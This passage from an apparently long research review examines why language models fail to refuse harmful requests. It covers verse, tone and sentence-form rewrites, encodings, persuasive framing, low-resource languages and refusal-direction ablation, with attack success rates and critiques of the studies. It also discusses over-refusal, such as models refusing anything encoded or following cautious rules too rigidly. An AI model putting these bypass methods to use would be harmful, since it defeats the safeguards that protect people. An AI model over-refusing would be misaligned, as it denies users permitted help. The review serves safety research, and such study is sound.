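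The OLMo models' training data is public, so the researchers could check how common these phrases were in it. Phrases that had turned a safe answer into a harmful one shared more word pairs with the training instructions than phrases that had not. The models may have learned to associate the phrases with harmless tasks.

Removing the phrase can also change what the user is asking for. A bare topic is hardly a request, so a model can respond with a harmless description. A training experiment by Xiao and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 1,000 harmless instructions, with many asking for lists in one set and for poems in another. Each model became more likely to answer harmful requests in the style it was trained on, and the effect grew with the share of training examples in that style. Adding a small number of safety examples in the same style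 largely prevented it.

Both this study and *Mood Matters* find that safety examples in the right style restore refusals, but their results differ on whether familiar wording makes refusal more likely. Commands are the most common form in training data, and models refused them most reliably. Requests for lists are also common, but models refused them less. Both results could hold if a wording's effect depends on whether it accompanied refusals or helpful answers during training. That explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since Klerings and colleagues found that the safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 were more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest of the data, and both models were still vulnerable. In any case, a phrase as ordinary as "create a list of" adds almost no processing difficulty.

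Xiao and colleagues measured how well their retrained models followed instructions in each style. They did not test whether removing the phrases changed how well the 36 models in the main comparison understood requests.

### Requests in verse

Verse is further from ordinary wording, and its metaphors make it harder to decode. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests into poems. Across 25 models, the average attack success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse, with one attempt per prompt. The increase varied widely by developer, with DeepSeek's models going from 10% to 72% and Anthropic's from 2% to 5%.

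The researchers report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same developer, but this holds only for some model families.

| Family | Smaller model, harmful answers in verse | Larger model, harmful answers in verse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.5% (nano) | 6.1% (GPT-5) |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.6% (Haiku) | 9.7% (Sonnet) |
| gpt-oss | 23.3% (20B) | 8.9% (120B) |
| Llama 4 | 49.6% (Scout) | 43.4% (Maverick) |
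| Qwen3 | 69.1% (32B) | 55.4% (Max) |

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to work out what a poem is asking for, or may refuse anything ambiguous. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. Their scoring cannot distinguish between them because it counts both a refusal and a harmless remark about the poem as safe. If smaller models gave safe answers mainly because they misunderstood the poems, it is unclear why the smaller gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen models gave more harmful answers than the larger ones. Researchers could test this directly by having each model restate the poem's request in prose, then comparing how the models responded to the poems they had understood.

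If poor comprehension does protect some small models, verse affects them the same way low-resource languages affected the small open models described earlier.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers casts doubt on whether poetic style alone is responsible. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) studied one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that attacks succeeded 10% of the time in prose and 47% of the time in verse. But the poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose requests on average and replaced explicit words with milder ones, and the model that wrote them had been instructed to mask the original request.

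The researchers removed individual poetic features from small samples of poems and added such features to prose. On average, each change reversed the safety verdict in about 16% of cases, and no single feature was decisive. Adding rhyme to 30 prose requests led to seven new harmful answers, but the researchers attribute these to the milder words the rhymes required. The evidence suggests that the model was reacting partly to the absence of alarming words.

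The model distinguished poems from prose. A simple classifier could tell them apart with 98.5% accuracy from the model's attention patterns, which reflect how much weight it gives to each part of the text. The same patterns predicted whether an answer would be safe with only about 66% accuracy. But a model can recognise a poem without understanding its request, and neither verse study measured competence on poems.

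Newer models are still vulnerable to unfamiliar wording. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models and found attack success rates of 4% for the original requests and 37% to 65% for literary rewrites. However, the rewrites also hid the request inside another task, so they added difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

### What rewording does to competence

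Other researchers have measured how wording affects ordinary accuracy, though with different models and rewordings. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, from flattering to threatening.

| Model | Lowest accuracy in any tone | Highest accuracy in any tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% |
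| GPT-5 nano | 71.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 73.0% |

Tone barely mattered for the first two models, but it changed accuracy by 11 or 12 points in the others. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models with very polite, neutral and very rude questions. Rudeness lowered accuracy in a few humanities tasks for two of them, and the differences largely disappeared when the researchers pooled the tasks.

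Rewording the content of a question can lower performance more. *RePro* (2026) reports that many models, especially small ones, did worse on rewritten mathematics problems, even though these had passed checks for validity and correct answers. One model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 10.5 to 21 points lower on the three easiest levels. Some other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer.

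Competence therefore also changes with wording, sometimes in both directions. In the study by Panda and Rai, the gap between the safest and least safe single tone was 3 to 12 points, depending on the set of requests, which is about the same range as the accuracy changes Dobariya and Kumar found. The comparison is rough, because averaging over 16 models hides larger changes in some of them and the same number of points may not mean the same loss of ability. Still, it gives no reason to think that a change of tone weakens refusals more than competence. The much larger increases for verse and for the worst sentence form could well exceed any loss of competence, but nobody in these studies gave the same models ordinary questions in those forms.

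## Encoded and convoluted requests

Some jailbreaks make a request far harder to process than verse or an odd tone does. Encoded requests replace letters with other symbols, so a model must decode the text to work out what the user wants. Convoluted requests use ordinary words but surround the question with role-play, extra instructions or unrelated material. If difficulty weakens refusal more than understanding, the effect should be largest for these requests.

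### Mismatched generalisation as an argument

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed mismatched generalisation, which Yong and colleagues later used to explain GPT-4's harmful answers in rare languages.

1. Pre-training is so much broader than safety training that a model picks up skills, such as reading a common encoding, that its safety training never touched.
2. The habit of following instructions extends to these kinds of input, but the habit of refusing does not.
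3. When a harmful request arrives in such a form, the model understands it and answers without regard to safety.

The prediction is that refusals will fail when the model understands the input but safety training did not cover that kind of input, regardless of how difficult it is to process. An unfamiliar form that is easy to read should get past refusals, while a very difficult one should not if developers included it in safety training.

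The second step is the weakest. Models also learn to follow instructions in post-training, so it is not obvious why instruction-following should extend further than refusal does. Outsiders cannot see what commercial safety training covers, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a refusal to training coverage and a harmful answer to a lack of it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hypothesis prominent but describes the reasons safeguards fail as still poorly understood.

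Wei and colleagues tested their account on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The table shows results for plain requests and two encodings. The first encoding came in two versions, so its rows give ranges.

| Model and input | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, plain | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4, first encoding | 9–16% | 81–88% | 3% |
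| GPT-4, second encoding | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3, plain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, first encoding | 0–3% | 94–97% | 3% |
| Claude v1.3, second encoding | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first encoding | 0% | 0–53% | 47–100% |

GPT-4 seems to have understood most of the requests in the first encoding and still refused most of them. It gave two to four more harmful answers than it did in plain English, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rate of harmful answers rose to 34% when GPT-4 also had to answer in an unusual form, so difficult input alone explains little of this better-known result.

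The second encoding supports the hypothesis better. Twenty of GPT-4's 32 replies were unclear, but five of the other 12 were harmful, compared with one of 31 in plain English. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, although 12 replies are few and may not be typical.

Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role-play, but it also refused a harmless one framed the same way. Wei and colleagues think Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. If so, it does matter which forms of request safety training covers, but the model partly learned to refuse role-play itself, whatever the request.

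### How good the answers are

Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as harmful, without scoring its quality. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that studies of this kind had overlooked a loss of ability. When they tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for requests in Scots Gaelic, GPT-4's replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own score for a reply is

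score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a useless reply. On this scale, simply searching replies for refusal phrases overstated their harmfulness by 0.48 on average, compared with human ratings.

Souly and colleagues then tested how 37 jailbreak methods affect a model's ability to answer, separately from its willingness. They applied the methods to harmful requests given to a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and to ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at stopping safety-trained models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers.

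This suggests that the same inputs damage both refusal and understanding. But the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as willing, even a confused one. Part of the correlation may therefore come from models that neither refused nor understood.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, and then used eight jailbreak methods to get past the refusals. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears, counting only questions the model did not refuse:

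tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Under the most damaging method it solved about 8%, a relative drop of about 91%. Other methods barely reduced its accuracy. Across the eight methods, the researchers found no clear link between how often a method got past refusals and how much it reduced accuracy. Eight methods are few for detecting such a link, so this does not strongly contradict the pattern that Souly and colleagues found across 37.

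The 91% loss is weak evidence about the effect of difficult input, because it came from a method in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. None of the eight methods used an encoding. Rewriting can change the question. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95% of the original arithmetic problems but only 52% of a set that GPT-4o had reworded twice, first to mention harmful things and then to mention unicorns and potions. The rewording was supposed to preserve the numbers and the logic, but it probably failed to do so in many of the problems.

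Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of arithmetic problems that mentioned harmful topics. Two of the rewriting methods got answers to more than 99% of them, while accuracy fell by no more than 26%. This apparent differential deficit is very large, but it may be inflated because the methods keep rewriting a request until the model stops refusing, and there was no comparable search for versions that made it get the arithmetic wrong.

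### Stronger models and longer inputs

Encodings impair the strongest models much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on encodings, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests. The table compares the weakest and strongest Claude models they tested, showing accuracy on plain questions and average accuracy under the jailbreaks.

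| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science | 65% to 39% | 92% to 87% |
| Biology knowledge | 82% to 55% | 90% to 88% |
| Virology | 48% to 33% | 72% to 67% |
| Laboratory protocols | 54% to 38% | 67% to 67% |
| Cloning scenarios | 58% to 40% | 97% to 73% |
| Average share of accuracy lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |

The cloning scenarios account for more than half of Opus 4.6's average loss, which would be about 3.5% without them. The cloning questions were already long, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), about seven times as many as on any other test.

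Performance fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed only recall. The average loss across models was 21.8% on graduate-level science, where thinking before answering helps most, and 12.0% on biology knowledge, where it hardly helps. Five tests are too few to be sure that reasoning is the cause, since the tests also differ in subject and length.

These figures probably understate the loss for an ordinary user, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best one for each jailbreak and test. They studied only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

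Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss was about as high in the largest Llama as in the smaller ones, so a more capable model brought no benefit. Both results can be right, because an encoding preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it, while a careless rewrite discards details that no model can recover.

Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was about as strong (0.72) among the nine that did not rely on encodings, so decoding is not the only reason length matters. Zhu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a model. It did not significantly predict the loss, either alone or after they controlled for length (a partial correlation of 0.13). With only 28 jailbreaks, though, the margin of error on the partial correlation runs from roughly −0.3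 to 0.5, so a moderate effect is still possible.

Perplexity is one measure of unfamiliarity, so this is some evidence that length harms understanding more than unfamiliarity does. Under mismatched generalisation, the important factor for refusals is how unfamiliar the input is relative to the model's safety training, which perplexity measures poorly. A long encoding that repeats a few symbols can be highly predictable yet absent from the safety examples. Researchers who control a model's safety training could independently vary the input's length and how well that training covers it, and measure refusals and accuracy for each combination.

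### What each level of ability predicts for refusal

The same encoding can be unreadable to one model and easy for another. Across three Claude models' answers to the graduate-level science questions, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and that Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. Refusals might fail because the input is hard to process, or because safety training did not cover requests in that form. The table shows what each explanation predicts at three levels of ability.

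| Model | Harmless question | Harmful request, if difficulty is the cause | Harmful request, if coverage is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak: cannot decode | No useful answer | Confused reply | Confused reply |
| Middling: decodes but answers badly | Poor answer | Fewer refusals, poor harmful answers | Fewer refusals, poor harmful answers |
| Strong: decodes and answers well | Good answer | Refusal, as in plain English | Good harmful answer |

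We cannot distinguish the two explanations by testing weak or mid-level models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confused replies in the first table fit both, and so do the poor answers that Souly and colleagues describe. To test whether coverage matters apart from difficulty, we need a model that handles the hard form almost as well as plain English.

Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort is such a model on most of the tests. The questions were harmless, so its scores do not show whether it would still have refused harmful requests. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models learned to read more encodings, unless safety training kept pace. If the difficulty of processing the input is the cause, the problem should instead shrink as models improve.

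### Why successful jailbreaks are a biased sample

Attackers and researchers try many inputs and keep those that get past refusals. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used came from bug bounty programs, professional testers and published papers. A collection selected this way can show that some difficult inputs defeat refusals, but not what difficult input does on average.

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests, and a researcher tests 100 ways of scrambling text on 50 harmful requests each. Even if none of them has any effect, the most successful one will typically appear to raise the rate to about 22% by chance. If only that result is published, readers will conclude that scrambling text weakens refusals.

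Wei and colleagues retested their three best methods on 317 new requests, and GPT-4 still gave harmful answers to at least 86% of them. The methods therefore work, and did not score well just because they were selected for their results on the first set of requests. But they were the best three of about thirty, and most of the simpler methods got harmful answers from GPT-4 on fewer than a quarter of requests.

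Choosing the best method for each request exaggerates the effect further. In the study by Souly and colleagues, only 6 of the 37 methods scored above 0.3 on GPT-4o, and the best scored 0.74. Picking the best method separately for each request raised the score to 0.95. Researchers don't make a similar selection when they measure understanding, because nobody collects inputs that ruin a model's arithmetic but leave its refusals intact.

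In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) shows that trying many readable rewordings of a refused request raises the chance of getting an answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each received about 65 requests that they had refused, with 25 new wordings of each request. GPT-4o gave at least a partial answer to 4.4% of the new wordings, but 28% of the requests got such an answer at least once. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 5.3% and 32%.

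The successes were also concentrated in certain requests. If every request had been equally likely to succeed on each attempt, around 70% of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The content of a request mattered more than its wording. Requests for ransom notes and similar texts succeeded 16% to 24% of the time, and requests for working malware never succeeded.

### Typing errors and simple encodings

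In a fairer test, researchers would choose the kinds of difficult input in advance and report every result. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) came close in *SORRY-Bench*, putting 440 harmful requests into 20 altered forms and reporting eight models' results on every form. They took the forms from earlier research, some of it on jailbreaks, so these aren't a random sample either.

Misspellings, the most ordinary difficulty they tested, changed the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled by between −2 and +12 percentage points, with an average of about +3. The share rose clearly in two small models, Gemma 7B (from 18% to 30%) and Llama 3 8B (from 22% to 30%). In the others, the change was within or near the range expected by chance. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, found larger rises of up to 11 to 21 points from random changes to characters, but they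 compared 25 altered attempts with a single unaltered one.

Encodings usually had the opposite effect. In seven of the eight models, all four made harmful answers less common. Llama 3 70B, for example, fulfilled 35% of the plain requests and at most 3% of the encoded ones. Xie and colleagues attribute this mainly to models failing to understand the requests, and they counted nonsensical answers as refusals. Evidently, a hard-to-read form chosen without regard to whether it works often leaves a model unable to help.

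GPT-4o was the exception, giving more harmful answers in two of the four encodings. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) separately measured how well it could read three of the four. They gave models harmless and harmful texts in the same simple encodings and asked only for the decoded text. The table combines the two studies.

| Input to GPT-4o | Harmless texts decoded exactly | Harmful requests decoded exactly | Harmful requests fulfilled |
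| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English | – | – | 30% |
| Encoding A | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Encoding B | 86% | 86% | 10% |
| Encoding C | 17% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-4o could not read encoding C, but it could read A and B equally well. It became less safe with A, as mismatched generalisation predicts, yet with B it gave far fewer harmful answers than in plain English. Safety training may have covered B and not A. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o read B less well in the other study, since Maskey and colleagues gave the models a worked example of each encoding. Either way, readability alone did not determine whether refusals failed.

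Readable text also had much larger effects than encodings. When Xie and colleagues added persuasive arguments in plain English, GPT-4o fulfilled between 82% and 95% of the harmful requests. These arguments made the requests longer but not difficult to read.

Maskey and colleagues also found signs that models can still refuse harmful requests when the requests are encoded. Across four encodings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded an average of 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful requests. GPT-4o's averages were 48% and 42%, and two other models could decode almost nothing of either kind.

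Claude's errors on harmful requests differed between encodings. In encoding C, most of its wrong answers were close to the original text, which suggests small decoding mistakes. In A and B, about a third of its answers had almost nothing in common with the original, although it decoded harmless texts nearly perfectly. Those answers look like refusals. If they are, Claude's safety training did extend at least partly to encoded text. The researchers count these as over-refusals, because decoding a harmful request doesn't mean carrying it out.

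However, a model that refuses anything encoded would look equally safe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared four models on encoded harmful and harmless requests. Their results were within 8 points of each other on the harmful requests but covered two thirds of the possible range on the harmless ones. Some models were evidently reacting to the request's content and others largely to its appearance.

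The same study found that models treated harmful and harmless requests less differently in code than in plain text. A published safety method increased the difference by nearly the same amount in both forms, so it remained smaller in code. In signal detection terms, this looks like a loss of discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, though poor decoding could be the cause.

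## Requests a model understands but does not refuse

A model that answers a harmful encoded request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Plain English requests are useful for studying the second failure, because a capable model is unlikely to misread them.

### A correct prediction and a harmful choice

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice dilemmas in which one action is normally the safe one. They added a few sentences of new facts that made that action harmful. In one example, a program is writing heavily to a file server. Leaving it alone is safe if it is a scheduled archiving job, but harmful if it is malicious software encrypting the files.

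On average, models kept their old answer after the new facts in 32.4% of the dilemmas they had first answered correctly. Choi and Kwon ran the same test on 200 commonsense questions, where the new facts changed the right answer but safety was not at stake. On those questions, the models kept their old answer about 15% of the time.

They also asked three of the models what the old action would now lead to.

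| Model | Kept old answer, safety | Kept old answer, commonsense | Harm predicted correctly in the failed safety dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% | 75.6% (99 of 131) |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% | 94.2% (65 of 69) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 22.1% | 89.2% (107 of 120) |

Together, the three models predicted the harm correctly in 84.7% of the dilemmas they failed. GPT-5.4 did so about as often in the dilemmas it failed as in those it got right (94.0%), so poor foresight does not explain its failures.

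This is direct evidence that a model can understand a harm and still choose it. It is not evidence about processing difficulty, because the new facts were a few plain sentences, no harder to read than the rest of the dilemma. Unlike a jailbroken model, which breaks a rule it should follow, these models mostly erred by following a cautious rule too rigidly.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem is worse for safety than for other subjects. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 55.8 points, and the average gap without it is 13.9 points. The commonsense average also combines two tests. On the test about social situations, arguably the closer comparison, models kept the old answer 19.1% of the time, and Qwen3-32B did so more often than on safety (21.5% against 16.2%). Choi and Kwon therefore built 73 pairs of safety and non-safety scenarios with the same format and similar length. Across four models,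 persistence was 11.9 points higher for safety, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B accounted for most of the difference. GPT-5.4, which had the clearest split between prediction and choice, showed no significant difference.

Some of the failures may also reflect doubt about the new facts. When the researchers told seven models that the facts were unverified, the models kept their old answers 44.4% of the time on average, up from 25.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 17% to 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the new facts as invented or manipulative in 14 of 21 failures examined. A model can correctly predict what would follow if a report were true and still choose as if it were false, which is not a loss of moral judgment.

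Doubt explains the other models' failures less well. In nine of them, only 2 of 73 failures involved distrust of the facts, while 71% involved rejecting a whole type of action regardless of the circumstances.

### What a refusal direction is

For harmful requests in other languages, most of the evidence of this kind comes from models' internal activity. As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers usually take the list at the last word fragment, which strongly influences how the reply begins. They average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract:

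v = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

The result, v, is a direction. For a new request x, whose internal state is h(x), they calculate a score:

s(x) = h(x) · v

This means multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding the results. The further the state lies towards the harmful average, the higher the score.

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction of this kind can control refusal. Removing it from a model's activity suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it could make the model refuse harmless ones (summarised in *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026). Researchers therefore call it the refusal direction.

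The direction's name is more specific than the calculation justifies, because a difference between two averages captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of requests, including topic and vocabulary. Aziz and colleagues calculate a direction in much the same way and call it a harmfulness direction. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters because, as an earlier section described, strengthening one can have a separate effect on a model from strengthening the other.

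Researchers also dispute whether the refusal direction works across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested 14 languages and found that the direction taken from English could bypass refusals in the others too. But they also found that models separated harmful from harmless requests most clearly in English.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Refusal directions transferred broadly when they came from languages in which the model's safety training works well or partly works, but those from languages in which it mostly fails did not reliably change refusals in any language. So universality seems to hold mainly where refusal already works, but the weakening hypothesis concerns the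 languages where it doesn't.

### Harm that is readable but not refused

Aziz and colleagues found that three models refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. They then asked whether the harm was still readable in the requests that the models answered. They took a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance for even the weakest.

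Harmful requests in low-resource languages therefore still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in high-resource languages. If a model refuses only when the score is above a fixed threshold, many harmful requests would then fall below it. In signal detection terms, the model would keep much of its discrimination, but its threshold would be too high for the lower scores.

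It is less clear how well the internal score still separates the two kinds of request. An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, compared with the 1.1 calculated earlier from refusal rates in low-resource languages. In a language with an AUC near 0.85, the internal score would therefore separate them only a little better than the model's refusals do. The evidence that a model understands requests it does not refuse is stronger for languages that combine a much higher AUC with few refusals.

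*Minionese* used a stricter set of requests. Ifebi and colleagues started with 385 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each, replacing the harmful phrases but keeping the sentence structure and length. They produced both versions in 18 languages with four kinds of alteration, including plain translation and mixing English with another language. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

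Ifebi and colleagues found, as other studies had, that refusals mostly fell as languages became rarer. They then trained simple classifiers to detect harm in plain translations from the models' internal activity. The AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all but the rarest group of languages. The languages above that threshold include Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, in which the models often failed to refuse. In the rarest group the signal faded, and the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu was close to chance in the late layers.

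If both results are right, models fail to refuse in two ways. In moderately rare languages, the model has some information about harm, but this does not produce a refusal. In the rarest languages, the model may barely detect the harm, so its failure to refuse looks more like a failure of understanding.

But the paper's own breakdown gives less support to the first kind than its summary suggests. Ifebi and colleagues sorted the failures by whether the harm signal, the refusal signal, or both were weak. In most failures, both were weak. They did not find an adequate harm signal with a suppressed refusal in any model, which is the pattern that would best fit "understood but not refused". A harm signal too weak to trigger refusal could come from partial understanding.

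The behavioural results also need some caution. The researchers counted every harmful request that a model did not refuse as a successful attack if the reply passed basic checks of its language and length, so a fluent but irrelevant reply would count. One alteration converted requests to the Latin alphabet, which Yoruba already uses, so little should have changed in the Yoruba requests apart from accents. Yet Qwen2.5 7B's compliance with them fell from 75% to zero. An error in preparing or scoring those requests seems more likely than a real effect. Such an error would not affect the analysis of internal activity described above, which used plain translations.

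### Does similarity between internal states show understanding?

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied how models with 7 or 8 billion parameters handle harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests, then wrote second versions adapted to local culture. From the models' internal activity, the researchers conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but do not pass them on to the mechanism that produces refusals.

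They support this with two measurements. The first is the share of the English refusal direction that reappears when a model reads harmful requests in the other language:

retained share = (v_English · v_other) / (v_English · v_English) × 100%

The retained share, which would be 100% for English itself, was below 10% in all but one combination of model and language. The cosine similarity between the directions for the literal and localised versions was between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

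The low retained share is good evidence that the models represent these requests differently from harmful English ones, but the high similarity is weak evidence that they understand the requests, because it compares two versions in the same language. Someone who knows no Twi could see that two versions of a Twi sentence look alike. The calculation also subtracts the same harmless average from both versions, so anything distinctive about the harmless set, such as its topics, makes the two results more similar. A model that recognized little more than the language and a few familiar words might produce the same figures.

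The retained share does not predict refusals well either. The table shows this share for the literal translations, along with the average probability that the models would begin their replies with one of a list of standard refusals.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 | Probability of a standard refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
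| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% | 0.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% | 0.2% |

Hausa retained almost none of the English direction but had by far the highest probability of refusal. Swahili in Llama retained the most, yet Swahili's average probability of refusal was as low as Twi's and Amharic's. These probabilities are a rough measure because they don't count refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language.

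Native speakers who read the models' replies judged Mistral's understanding weak in all four languages and the other models' understanding mixed or inconsistent, with frequent repetition and, in Amharic, corrupted script. Oppong and colleagues describe a coherent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. This is better evidence of understanding than the cosine figures, but it is a single example, and they acknowledge that their internal evidence is correlational.

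Replies to harmless requests also suggest a loss of competence. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models gave more off-target or incoherent replies to harmless prompts in African languages than to the same prompts in English, with no clear difference in refusals.

In Ivanova's results, the similarity between two languages' directions only partly matched the effect of one direction on refusals in the other language. Two internal states can therefore look alike without playing the same role in the model, so changing a direction and observing what happens gives better evidence of its role than measuring its similarity to another.

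### Safety features that also carry the language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked at why the same direction might work differently across languages. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activity into many features, each active on only some inputs. They picked out the features that best predicted whether a reply would be harmful and those that best identified the language of the request, then measured how similar the two groups were. They tested three models in eight languages, none as rare as Twi.

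The safety features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were strongest in the late layers, where they overlapped substantially with the language features. In Gemma 2 9B, the two sets overlapped little. When the researchers suppressed the features linked to harmful replies in Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful replies. But Llama and Qwen also used much less Hindi, while Gemma continued to use it. Swapping Vietnamese safety features for Chinese ones had a still larger effect on Qwen, reducing harmful replies by 4 percentage points and the share of the text in Vietnamese by 61.

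The overlap could explain why refusals might depend on the language of a request, apart from how well a model understands it. Aziz and colleagues studied the same three models. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% in high-resource languages to 70.3% in low-resource ones, Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5%, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%. These results fit the idea that tying safety to language makes refusals fragile, but three models are too few to establish it, and Gemma may have had better multilingual training.

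Upadhyaya and Sikdar's features predict whether a model's reply will be harmful. They do not establish what the model understood, because a confused model may give a harmless reply to a request it never recognised as harmful.

### More safety training as a repair

Repairing a model can reveal more about why it fails to refuse than measuring similarity can. If training it to refuse in more languages restores its refusals without improving its competence in those languages, it must already have understood the requests well enough to refuse them. The failure would then have come from gaps in its safety training, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

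In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests in six languages, using a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity. They then trained it on ordinary conversations to protect its general abilities, and tested it on 100 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The table shows attack success rates for the best-performing version, whose ordinary conversations were all in English.

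| Language | In the six-language training? | Original model | After English-only safety training | After six-language safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Yes | 4.7% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Spanish | Yes | 4.5% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Korean | Yes | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Arabic | Yes | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | Yes | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Amharic | Yes | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
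| Mandarin | No | 5.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Greek | No | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Vietnamese | No | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

Exam accuracy, measured in English, Spanish, Arabic and Swahili, stayed about the same or rose slightly in most cases. This looks like the pattern the coverage explanation predicts, a gain in safety with no gain in competence.

However, the original model gave harmful answers about as often in English as in Korean or Greek, and least often in Swahili and Amharic, so there was hardly any language gap to repair. Dunca and colleagues say that their automatic grader is inaccurate in Swahili and Amharic, which makes the low starting rates there doubtful. The study therefore can't show that safety training restores refusals in a language where they had failed.

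The rate fell by an average of 85% in the three languages left out of the training, compared with 67% in the six it included. If the original problem had been a lack of safety examples in each language, the included languages should have improved more. The training may have strengthened recognition of harm in general, or it may have made the model less willing to answer anything. The researchers did not test harmless requests, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

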